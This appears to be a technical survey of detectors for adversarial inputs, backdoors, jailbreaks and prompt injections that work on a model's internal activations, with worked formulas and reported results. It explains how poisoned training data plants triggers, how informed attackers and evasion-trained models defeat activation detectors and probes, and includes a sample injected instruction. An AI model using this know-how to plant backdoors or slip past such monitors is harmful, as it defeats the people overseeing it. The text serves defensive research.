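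A fractional number of dimensions makes sense if dimension is defined by growth. Double the radius around a point on a line, and the number of neighbours within it doubles. On a flat surface it quadruples, and in a solid it grows eightfold. If N₁ neighbours lie within radius r₁ and N₂ within r₂, then

dimension = ln(N₂/N₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, is the value this approaches as the radius shrinks towards zero. In practice, Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k between a point and its k nearest neighbours:

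LID ≈ −1 / average of ln(rᵢ/r_k) over the k neighbours

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of about 1.7. Four neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 12.5, because the number of neighbours grows from one to four as the radius increases only from 3.4 to 4.

An ordinary image and its neighbours lie on a surface with relatively few dimensions. An attacker can usually change every pixel, so the altered image can leave that surface in any direction. Its nearest neighbours then tend to come from several surfaces, and together these neighbours span more dimensions than any one surface.

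Ma and colleagues computed the LID at every layer, using as few as 20 neighbours from a batch of 100 ordinary images, and trained a small classifier on the results. The training data included attacks, so this is only partly an outlier test. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's AUC ranged from 0.82 to nearly 1.00 across five attacks, higher than kernel density's on all of them. When trained only on the single-step attack, it still scored 0.82 to 0.93 on the other four. The researchers also tried attacks that used knowledge of how the detector worked. These failed at least 95% of the time, but later tests reversed that result.

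### Mahalanobis distance

Plain distance treats every direction in feature space alike, although activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring how far a point lies from the average relative to the usual spread. If μ is the average of a class and the features vary independently, the squared distance is

d² = (x₁ − μ₁)² / variance₁ + (x₂ − μ₂)² / variance₂ + …

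If a class has its mean at (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25 along the two axes, the point (3, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9/4 = 2.25 from the mean, and the point (0, 1.5) has one of 2.25/0.25 = 9. The second point is half as far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but it is the stronger outlier because members of this class rarely lie that far from the mean in that direction.

The full formula also accounts for features that rise and fall together. It replaces the separate variances with a covariance matrix Σ, a table of how each pair of features varies jointly:

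d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The point (1, 1) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1.05 from the mean, while (1, −1) has a squared distance of 20. The second point is much farther away because features with this correlation rarely take values of opposite sign this large, even though each value is common by itself.

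Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used this distance to the nearest class as a detector. They gave each class its own mean but estimated one covariance matrix for all classes. If the classes form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, their probabilities take the same form as those from a standard classifier's output layer. Other arrangements could produce the same probabilities, so this doesn't prove that real activations form such clouds. As a check, Lee and colleagues classified images by their nearest class mean, and the accuracy matched the network's own.

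The detector measures the distance at several layers and takes a weighted sum. It caught unfamiliar data as well as attacks. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, it separated new CIFAR-10 photos from photos of house numbers with an AUC of up to 0.99. Generative models had failed on the same pair of datasets, giving higher likelihoods to the house numbers. The detector's result is good for an outlier test, but it also means that the detector flags a harmless photo of a house number the same way it flags an attack.

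### Why the scores vary so much

Ma and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both tested their detectors on CIFAR-10 against versions of a strong attack that searches for a very small effective change. They used different networks, and the AUCs were far apart:

| Measure | Test by Ma and colleagues | Test by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with an uncertainty score | 0.94 | 0.56 |
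| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Not tested | 0.96 |

The newest measure performed best in both tests, but the older ones did so much worse in the second that a single AUC is a poor predictor of how well a detector would work on another network.

The choice of layer is one source of this variation. In Ma and colleagues' network, LID distinguished attacks only in the late layers and did best at the last one. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often separated attacks better than the final features did. They therefore weighted the layers, learning the weights from examples of attacks, which makes the detector depend on the attacks it has seen. On house numbers, its AUC against one attack fell from 0.96 to 0.72 when the weights were learned from a different attack.

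Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2020), in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, tested detectors that had no attacks to learn from. They adapted the LID and Mahalanobis detectors to use only a small set of clean images, and the competing detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.30 to 0.79. Their own method projects an image's activations onto many random sets of directions and finds the nearest class average in each. The nearest class should be the same in nearly every set for an ordinary image but vary more for an adversarial one. This method reached AUCs of 0.92 to 0.98 under the same limits, although the attackers in the test knew only the classifier and so did not target the detector.

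Scores also depend on how confidently the model gives its wrong answer. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found that LID was unreliable when this confidence varied from attack to attack, and ineffective against adversarial images that the attacker had built on a different model. Both problems can arise even when the attacker doesn't know that a detector exists.

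More generally, distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. If two random points in d dimensions have independent coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution, the squared distance between them averages 2d, and its standard deviation is √(2/d) of that average. In two dimensions this fraction is 100%, so some points are much closer together than others. In 512 dimensions it is about 6%, so nearly all points are about equally far apart. The coordinates of real activations are far from independent, which weakens the effect, but a density estimate still has few close neighbours to work with.

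The covariance matrix has a similar difficulty. With 512 features it contains 131,328 different numbers to estimate, and with 4,096 features about 8.4 million. If the reference set has fewer examples than there are features, some directions show no variation and the matrix has no inverse. A common remedy, shrinkage, blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one. This makes the calculation possible but loses some detail about how the features vary together.

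Training a classifier to resist adversarial images can also make them harder to detect from its activations. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported in 2024 that Mahalanobis distance detected adversarial images with an AUC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier, but did no better than chance on one trained to resist them. Perhaps an attack that fools a resistant classifier has to change the image so much that its activations resemble those of the wrong class.

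### MeetSafe and the selection of features

If most activations carry no sign of an attack, a detector can ignore them. MeetSafe, a 2025 detector for image classifiers, starts with a random pool of up to 500 hidden features and keeps the ten that shift most, relative to their normal variation, when a simple attack alters the image. It then uses these features to estimate the density around a new image from the distances to its eight nearest neighbours. Using so few features also saves memory. By the designers' estimate, an older detector that used a full covariance matrix would have needed over 370 gigabytes for one common image network.

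MeetSafe combines this density score with two others. One measures unusual variation in directions where ordinary images vary little, and the other compares the model's answers before and after simplifying the image. A statistical model fitted to harmless images turns the three scores into one. The detector flags anything stranger than 90% of those images, so by design it flags about one ordinary image in ten.

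The designers report an accuracy of at least 74% against informed attackers on CIFAR-10. Guessing gives about 50%. Accuracy was 99% on handwritten digits but only 54% to 62% on STL-10, a collection of larger photographs. The test was also fairly generous, because an attacked image counted as a success whenever the classifier still labelled it correctly, and the classifiers had been specially trained to be more robust.

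The selected features contributed little. Against informed attackers on CIFAR-10, their density score alone was 52% accurate, barely better than guessing. The score for unusual variation alone reached 79%, more than the 74% for all three combined, although the designers note that earlier researchers had broken this kind of test. Kernel density, LID and Mahalanobis distance did even worse, catching almost none of the informed attacks on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues' early success against their own attack was therefore probably due to that attack being weak.

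### Unusual reasons for an answer

All these detectors look for unusual activations, but a model may handle an unusual input in the normal way. And a photo with a small backdoor trigger might look ordinary even though the model labels it for an abnormal reason.

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center proposed looking directly for abnormal reasons behind a model's output. He imagined an AI system that predicts what security cameras will see in a vault containing a diamond. Normally, the system predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond is still there. It might predict the same picture for a different reason if a thief were about to tamper with the cameras.

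Mechanistic anomaly detection means finding an explanation for a model's behaviour on trusted inputs, then testing whether it also accounts for the behaviour on a new input. If f(x) is a measurable aspect of the model's output, the task is to work out how much of the gap between f(x) and its average on trusted data comes from the normal causes of variation. Christiano suggested backdoors as a clean test, because the researcher knows that two different mechanisms are present. He also acknowledged that ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and experiments since then have used rougher substitutes.

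EleutherAI trained language models to answer correctly when a question came from Alice and to use a faulty rule when it came from Bob. It then trained detectors only on easy questions from Alice and tested whether they could detect the use of Bob's rule on hard questions. In the first version, a detector could succeed just by telling the names apart. The researchers therefore added more names and tested on names that weren't in the detectors' training data, which made the task harder on several datasets.

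In EleutherAI's 2024 tests on Mistral 7B, a small language model, Mahalanobis distance on activations reached an average AUC of 0.87, and a method that used statistics from the whole batch of test questions reached 0.94. EleutherAI also tried a more mechanistic approach, which estimated how much the answer would change if the activations of particular components were replaced with their averages. The group's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that this approach did not consistently beat tests that used activations alone.

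*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) repeated the work on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.74 on Llama and 0.82 on Mistral in the same paper. The average across detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models on arithmetic questions, but about 0.5 for both when the task was to judge the sentiment of a text, even though both had learned to treat Alice and Bob differently. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

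Different activation-based detectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same problems, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their scores in two comparisons, so adding more of them would help little. EleutherAI found that the distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob explained the results well. A distance test can detect little difference between a model's two ways of answering if their activations are close together.

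Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record the loss, which measures how poorly the altered model predicts a given answer. For a new input x, they use the answer that the original model gave. The score is

score(x) = average correlation between the loss on x and the loss on each trusted example

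Suppose a model labels a photo "aeroplane" because it shows wings. Weight changes that make the model worse at recognising trusted aeroplanes should then also make it worse on this photo. If the label really came from a chequerboard trigger in the corner, the losses on the trusted aeroplanes and on this photo should be less closely linked, and the score will be low. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to rely on weights that hardly affect normal behaviour, because otherwise it would harm the model's performance and be noticed.

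The method reached AUCs of at least 0.98 across several types of trigger on language models with backdoors, including models altered to make their activations look normal, which defeated activation-based detectors. On image models, it averaged 0.93 on a score that combines attacks stopped with accuracy kept, while the next best method averaged 0.83. The evidence on adversarial examples is preliminary. The method requires computing a loss for every altered copy of the model, which takes much more computation than a single distance.

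### Learning only from harmless prompts

Jailbreaks change quickly, so a detector that needs no examples of them would be useful. Several recent detectors for language models therefore compare an input's activations with those from legitimate prompts.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses Mahalanobis distance, with shrinkage to stabilise the covariance matrix. Its reference set contains both harmless prompts and plainly worded harmful requests, so the detector treats a harmful request as normal unless someone has disguised it. The detector separated several types of jailbreak well from the reference prompts, but an operator would need another filter for undisguised harmful requests.

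Legitimate users' inputs can easily fall outside the reference set. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested two simple detectors for models that accept images and text. One used the distance to the three nearest harmless examples, and the other used Mahalanobis distance. Both learned from just 414 harmless examples and outperformed more elaborate systems on a standard test. Their performance dropped sharply when the researchers added harmless inputs of an unfamiliar kind. The standard test had hidden this problem because its harmless inputs came from the same collection as the reference examples.

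Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, follow a prompt through all the model's layers. At each layer, they rank a fixed set of reference prompts by closeness to the new one and note where the nearest harmless prompts rank. If four plainly harmful requests are closer than any harmless prompt, the nearest harmless one ranks fifth. Ordinary prompts tend to stay near harmless ones throughout, while jailbreaks tend to start near harmful requests and drift towards harmless ones in later layers, as the disguise takes effect. An outlier test trained only on the paths of harmless prompts flags the unusual paths.

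Across ten kinds of jailbreak, the detector's average AUC was 0.94 on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. It caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and only 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak and the rest were ordinary, only about 1 alarm in 530 would be real.

Zhang and colleagues also ran tests against informed attackers. An earlier detector that compares activations with a typical refusal caught almost none of the attacks, while the new one caught 85% on another small model, Vicuna 7B. Most feature-space detectors have weaker results. But the team designed both the detector and the attack on it, as Ma and colleagues had done with LID, so an attack by independent researchers would be a more convincing test.

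## Backdoor triggers and separation in feature space

Most outlier tests compare an input with ordinary examples that the defender trusts. With a backdoor, that trust may be misplaced, because the attacker has often put malicious examples into the training data.

To plant the white-square trigger from the earlier example, an attacker might take a few hundred photos of things other than parrots, add the square, label them "parrot" and put them in a public collection that a developer downloads. Training adjusts the model's weights until its answers match the labels. These photos have little in common except the square, so the easiest way to fit them is to treat the square as a sign of a parrot. Ordinary photos have no square, so the model's accuracy on them hardly changes.

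An attacker needs few of these "poisoned" examples. Tran, Li and Mądry (*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, 2018) added 250 poisoned images to the 5,000 in one CIFAR-10 class, with triggers as small as one pixel. Across eight such attacks, the models gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.8% of test images with the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92–93%.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes other ways to plant a backdoor. Some attackers leave every label correct, and others alter the weights of a finished model without touching the data.

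### Why poisoned examples might form a group

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) trained a classifier on photos of road signs. Some showed stop signs with a sticky note on them and were labelled as speed limits. The poisoned model labels real speed limit signs as speed limits because it detects the features of a speed limit sign, but it gives the altered stop signs the same label because it detects the features of a stop sign plus a note.

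The model still has to distinguish ordinary stop signs from speed limit signs, so the activations of the poisoned photos should stay fairly close to those of stop signs. Training doesn't require it to distinguish one real speed limit sign from another. The gap between the poisoned photos and real speed limit signs should therefore be wider than the variation among the real signs. Tran and colleagues add that training tends to amplify the trigger's effect on the activations, because the trigger alone is enough to determine the label.

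### Cleaning a training set or screening an input

A defender can look for this gap before the model is deployed or while it is running. The two best-known methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures, clean a training set. Both need the full set of suspect examples and look for a separate group among those that share a label. The developer then removes that group and retrains the model, after which the trigger should no longer work.

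Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't do this, so they have to screen inputs as they arrive. ONION, STRIP and SentiNet all take this approach. ONION deletes suspicious words from a sentence, STRIP alters an image and checks how the model's answer changes, and SentiNet examines an explanation of the answer.

False alarms matter less when cleaning training data than when screening inputs, because the developer loses only one example out of thousands by wrongly flagging a training photo, but may turn away a customer by wrongly flagging an input. However, missing a small share of the poisoned examples may leave the backdoor intact.

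### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues train the model on the suspect data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every example. For each label, they compress the activations to ten numbers per example and split the examples into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters settle.

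K-means splits every class in two, poisoned or not, so the defender still has to decide whether either cluster is malicious. The most reliable check was to retrain the model without one cluster and have the new model classify the removed examples. The new model has not learned the trigger, so it should mostly label a poisoned stop sign "stop sign". Chen and colleagues divide the number of removed examples that the new model assigns to their given label by the number it assigns to the most common other label. A ratio below 1 suggests poison. For the handwritten digit 0, the ratio was 0.01 for a poisoned cluster and 15.18 for a clean one.

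Checks that needed less computation gave less clear results. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the clusters usually held 85% and 15% of its examples, while clean classes split more evenly. But one clean class split 70 to 30, almost the same as the 71 to 29 split in a class of warning signs that was 30% poisoned. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated two clusters are, ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones.

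In these early tests, the clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly when 10% of the digits were poisoned, compared with 58.6% when the researchers clustered raw pixels. It made no errors on the road signs or on film reviews in which the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse". But the triggers were conspicuous, and the attackers did not try to avoid detection.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues replace the clusters with a score for each example. For each class, the method works as follows:

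1. Train the model on the suspect data and record the activations h(x) of every example x with that label.
2. Centre the activations by subtracting their average, μ.
3. Find the direction v, a list of numbers with length 1, along which the centred activations vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((h(x) − μ) · v)², its squared position along that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores.

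The developer then retrains the model from scratch on what is left.

Suppose five images are labeled "parrot" and each has two activations. Four show parrots, and the fifth shows a cat with a white square.

| Image | Activations | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot A | (1, 3) | (−2, 0) | 2 |
| Parrot B | (3, 1) | (0, −2) | 2 |
| Parrot C | (1, 1) | (−2, −2) | 8 |
| Parrot D | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 |
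| Cat with square | (7, 7) | (4, 4) | 32 |

The average is (3, 3). The centred points vary most along the diagonal, so v is (1/√2, 1/√2). The cat's position along v is (4 + 4)/√2, or about 5.7, and squaring it gives a score of 32. Removing the highest-scoring point removes the cat, and removing the top two also removes parrot C.

The method works because the poisoned group itself stretches the data. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the averages of the two groups are a distance D apart, then along the line between them

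variance = average variance within the groups + ε(1 − ε)D²

In the example, ε is 0.2 and D² is 50, so the gap contributes 8 of the total variance of 8.8, which is enough to make its direction the one with the greatest variance.

A smaller poisoned group has to lie further away to have the same effect. Tran and colleagues prove that the direction separates the groups reliably if D² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on either group's variance in any direction. That is a gap of about 11σ with 5% poison and 24σ with 1%. The method can also succeed with smaller gaps, but this proof doesn't guarantee it.

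The defender has to guess the maximum number of poisoned examples, and the method removes one and a half times that number from every class. With a guess of 250, it removes 375 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. If only one class is poisoned and it contains no more than 250 poisoned images, at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are harmless.

In the main results from 2018, the method removed every poisoned image in nine of 16 attacks. In the worst case it left 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the retrained model gave the attacker's label to 2% of triggered images, close to the 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. The method also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a more varied "pets" class. It failed when applied to raw pixels, which supports the idea that training amplifies the trigger.

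### The assumption of latent separability

Both methods assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and ordinary examples with the same label occupy different regions of some feature space. Abbasi and colleagues show that many newer methods keep a version of this assumption and try to make it easier to satisfy.

SPECTRE, from 2021, detects poisoned examples when natural variation hides the gap between them and clean ones. Suppose photos of parrots vary mainly in background colour, with a variance of 100 in that direction. Along the trigger direction, the variance within each group is 1, and a 5% poisoned group lies 10 units away, so the total variance is 5.75. Spectral signatures uses the direction of greatest variance, which here is the background, so it would miss the attack. SPECTRE first estimates how the clean examples vary, using statistics that a few poisoned examples can't distort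 much. It then rescales the activations so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction. The background variance falls to about 1, leaving the trigger direction with the largest variance.

Deep k-NN checks whether an example's nearest neighbours in feature space have the same label. It therefore assumes that a poisoned example lies among examples of another class. ASSET tries to create a gap between clean and poisoned examples, rather than rely on an existing one, by making the model behave differently on the two.

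Abbasi and colleagues consider triggers that change from one input to the next especially difficult because they may not produce a compact group. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) documents that attackers can also build backdoors whose poisoned examples do not separate from ordinary ones.

### Triggers and natural features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) question whether poisoned examples are outliers at all. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photos in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to answer "cat" when shown a hat on something else. But a collection could contain many cats in hats by chance. An attacker may not even need to change the training data, because adding a tennis ball to a photo can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier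 answer "tennis ball".

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature broadly, as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "has cat ears". "Contains the trigger" is also a feature by this definition. To call it unnatural, a defender would need to know which features natural images have and how often, and nobody has a formal description of that. The same training set could therefore come from an attack or from innocent collection. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack. Their argument relies on examples and this gap in knowledge, unlike the cryptographic proofs that some backdoors are undetectable.

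*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to triggers that work on unpoisoned models. The silhouette scores of image sets with and without these triggers overlapped, and many of the clean sets looked more suspicious than the sets with triggers.

The alternative assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues propose is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average success at giving the training label to examples with a feature, when k other examples with that feature are in the training set. Then

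strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Adding one more photo of a rare dog breed to the training set may noticeably help a model with that breed, while adding one more photo with grass in it changes little. A backdoor has to be strong at some number of examples, because the trigger has no effect on the model when no training examples contain it, but does once the attacker has added enough. If some natural feature is stronger than the backdoor, it would make a better trigger, so Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to single out the attacker's trigger.

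This is a reasonable definition of what a detector can find, but it doesn't fully match what a defender wants. A weaker backdoor can still do harm, and the model may need a strong natural feature to recognise a rare breed.

To apply the idea, the researchers trained 100,000 small models for each experiment, each on a random part of CIFAR-10. They used these models to estimate how much each training example affects the model's answer on every other example. Poisoned examples should strongly reinforce one another, so an algorithm searches for such groups and removes the examples that appear in them most often. The table gives the share of triggered test images that the retrained models classified correctly in four of the eight experiments.

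| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poisoned | 20% | 20% | 31% | 86% | 85% |
| Wrong labels, 5% poisoned | 13% | 13% | 14% | 86% | 83% |
| Correct labels, images also altered adversarially, 5% poisoned | 42% | 51% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Correct labels, no adversarial changes, 10% poisoned | 52% | 57% | 72% | 71% | 85% |

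Activation clustering and spectral signatures did far worse against wrong labels than in their original tests, although the networks and attacks were different. Inverse self-paced learning, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones, scored slightly higher than the new method in six of the eight experiments. The new method's main advantage was its consistency, with scores between 83% and 85% in all eight, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about two or three percentage points.

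The strongest-feature assumption failed at first in the second experiment in the table. The training set had so many poisoned examples that the backdoor worked equally well with half of them missing, so its measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on 30% of the data instead of 50%, which raised the AUC of the strength estimate from 0.61 to 0.99. They diagnosed the problem by examining the backdoor's strength, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing which examples are poisoned.

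### Code and language models

Later tests on models that read computer code show that how well spectral signatures work depends on the settings. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, poisoned models that describe what code does, typically using a few lines of code that never run as the trigger. In six of nine attack scenarios, the usual settings were not the best. In one of them, the attack still worked 100% of the time after cleaning with the usual settings, but only 4% of the time with the best ones.

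The best number of directions depended on how much of the data was poisoned. At 1%, attacks succeeded 11% of the time on average when scoring used ten or more directions, and 98% of the time when it used one to three. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better. This fits the variance formula, since a small poisoned group adds little variance and its direction may rank well below the first. But a defender rarely knows how much of the data is poisoned. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a newer model, one of three attacks still succeeded every time, even with adjusted settings.

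Le and colleagues also found that the share of poisoned examples removed poorly predicted whether the backdoor survived, with a rank correlation of 0.31. The share of the remaining data that was clean was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.76. This makes sense if a few leftover poisoned examples are enough to teach the model the trigger.

Without a trigger, poisoned examples may not separate from clean ones in feature space. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) studied an attack that replaces safe code in the training data with insecure code that does the same job. Neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering could isolate the poisoned examples in three code models. This attack is not strictly a backdoor, but the developer faces the same task of finding the poisoned examples.

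Some recent methods look for separation outside the activations. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare the wording of the answers in the training data. Poisoned answers tend to be more alike than ordinary ones because the attacker wants a particular output. An attacker who wants varied outputs would presumably be harder to catch this way.

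Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, use gradients, which describe how each training example would change the model's weights. They argue that an ordinary example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one also has to teach it the trigger, which spreads the change over more directions. Their score measures this spread. If p₁ to p₁₆ are the relative sizes of the change in its 16 main directions, then

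score = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₆ ln p₁₆) / ln 16

The score is 0 if the whole change lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16. Each example gets its own score, so the method doesn't need the poisoned examples to form a cluster.

Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on question-answering data for Llama 2 7B, with triggers that included rare words and a biblical writing style. It caught every poisoned example in all 16 settings, and the backdoor never worked after retraining. CUBE, which clusters activations, caught at least 98%, but only about 19% to 55% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, compared with 54% to nearly 100% for GradSentry. GradSentry's score requires the answer from the training data, so in this form it can clean training data but not screen incoming prompts.

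*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) proposes a run-time classifier for people who have only the finished model. The classifier uses ten internal features taken from one known backdoor, on the theory that different backdoors share a mechanism.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses activations to search a pool of prompts for those that trigger a hidden behaviour. In a test with a Harry Potter backdoor, the pool contained 518 groups of ten prompts, and the Harry Potter group's score rose to about 5.9 standard deviations above normal. When the researchers also trained the model to evade this detection method, the backdoor became difficult to learn. This is some evidence that an attacker can't easily remove the backdoor's trace from the activations, although the researchers designed both the attack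 and the detection method.

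## Classifiers trained on a model's activations

Outlier tests learn only what ordinary inputs look like. A probe also learns from examples of attacks, so it can ignore unusual but harmless inputs, such as a question in Welsh. However, it may miss attacks unlike those in its training data.

### An early detector for images

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to the inner layers of an image classifier. They trained the classifier on CIFAR-10, froze its weights, and made an adversarial version of every training image. They then trained the detector to tell the altered images from the originals using only the classifier's activations. On new images, half of them altered, the detector was right over 80% of the time for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

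When the detector was trained on an attack that takes many small steps, it also detected a cruder attack that takes only one, but the reverse was not true. Training on faint changes usually let it catch strong ones too, but it often missed faint changes after training on strong ones.

One odd exception came from a test on larger photographs, where a detector trained on a faint attack did no better than chance against it, but a detector trained on a stronger version of the attack reached 78% on the faint one. The faint attack did leave a trace, which the first detector had not learned to find. A detector's failure is therefore weak evidence that the activations contain nothing to detect.

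An attacker who knew about the detector could reduce its performance to near chance. Metzen and colleagues then retrained it on such attacks, which brought its performance back above 70%, but they tested it only against the same kind of attack.

### The linear probe and its cost

Many probes for language models are much simpler than this. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

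s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

P(attack) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The second line turns the score s into a probability. Suppose a layer's three activations are 2, 0.5 and −1, their weights are 1.5, −2 and −1, and b is −1. Then s = 3 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the probability is about 0.88. Training adjusts the weights and b until the attacks in the training set get high probabilities and the ordinary inputs get low ones.

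The probe's weights define a direction in feature space, and the probe measures how far an input lies along it. Unlike a Mahalanobis test, the probe does not detect deviations from the average in any other direction.

A probe adds very little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. For a layer with 4,096 activations, the probe performs 4,096 multiplications per token. A model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 8 billion to process the same token, about two million times as many. However, the operator needs access to the activations, which a company that rents a model through a public interface usually lacks.

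The operator also has to choose which token's activations to use. A common choice is the last token of the prompt, because its activations depend partly on the tokens before it. The alternative is to score every token and combine the scores.

### Task drift

Prompt injections are hard for a probe to detect because the hidden instruction may be harmless in itself. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) thought it too difficult to define an instruction, let alone a malicious one, so in *Get my drift?* they looked for task drift, which is any departure from the user's task caused by outside text.

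Their method records the last token's activations twice, first when the model has read only the user's request and again when it has also read the document. The probe receives the difference:

Δ = h(request and document) − h(request)

Suppose someone asks for a summary of a page about bread. The subtraction removes much of what the two readings share, including the request, and leaves the effect of reading the page. If the page also contains the line "now translate this into French", that effect should include a second task.

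In both readings, the researchers put the text inside a short prompt asking the model to list the requests it was about to carry out. Later tests on one model suggested that this prompt made little difference.

The injected tasks in the training data were harmless, such as trivia questions placed in Wikipedia paragraphs. The test data also included jailbreaks and harmful requests, which were absent from the training data. At the best layers, linear probes still reached an AUC of at least 0.99 on all six models, which ranged from 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters.

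A probe could get a good score here just by detecting a sudden change of subject or a question. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested for this with pairs of documents containing the same question, written as an instruction in one ("please answer: what's the capital of France?") and as part of the prose in the other ("you may be wondering..."). On the smallest model, probes on two early layers did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.62 and 0.58, but those on later layers reached about 0.99. The later activations therefore contain some information about whether the text is addressed to the model.

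Another experiment used real chatbot conversations as the documents to summarise. These are full of instructions that users gave to another chatbot. The researchers used a second detector, which measures the distance between the two readings. The average score was 0.55 for clean documents, 1.57 for attacks and 1.15 for the conversations. When the prompt firmly told the model to ignore any instructions in the conversations, their average fell to 0.54. The score seems to reflect which instructions the model is likely to follow. This is useful, but it also means a harmless document full of instructions can look like an attack.

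The probe performed worse on a private collection of about 13,000 examples with longer documents, more languages and subtler wording. Its AUC was 0.934, compared with 0.959 for a commercial text classifier trained on data similar to the test set. Retraining the probe on similar data raised its AUC to 0.989. Abdelnabi and colleagues do not determine what the activations capture, and say the probe may rely partly on the text's structure instead of its meaning.

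*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested a probe and a text classifier on harmless examples chosen to resemble injections. The probe reached an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.709 for the text classifier. But an attacker who knew about the probe cut its true-positive rate from 100% to 48%, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of probes built for a commercial model. The Google DeepMind team wanted to catch requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Such requests are difficult to catch because harmless security questions look so much like harmful ones. The company has since deployed probes based on this work.

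The simplest design scores every token with a linear probe and averages the scores. This works for short prompts, but in a long one the average can hide a short harmful passage, as it can with perplexity. Suppose that each token in a harmful passage scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the detector flags any prompt with an average above 0. A 20-token prompt with ten harmful tokens gets (10 × 5 − 10 × 1)/20 = 2, so the detector flags it. If the same ten tokens sit in a million tokens of ordinary program code, the average is about −0.9999 and the detector misses them.

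An attention probe uses a weighted average and learns to give more weight to the more informative tokens, but this helps little in the million-token prompt. Even if each of the ten harmful tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, together they make up only about 1% of the total weight, and the score is still about −0.94.

MultiMax, one of the team's new designs, replaces the average with a maximum. It first passes each token's activations through a small network, which gives a new list y for each token j. Several sets of weights, called heads, then score every token, and the probe adds up the highest score from each head:

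score = Σ over heads of [max over tokens j of (v · yⱼ)]

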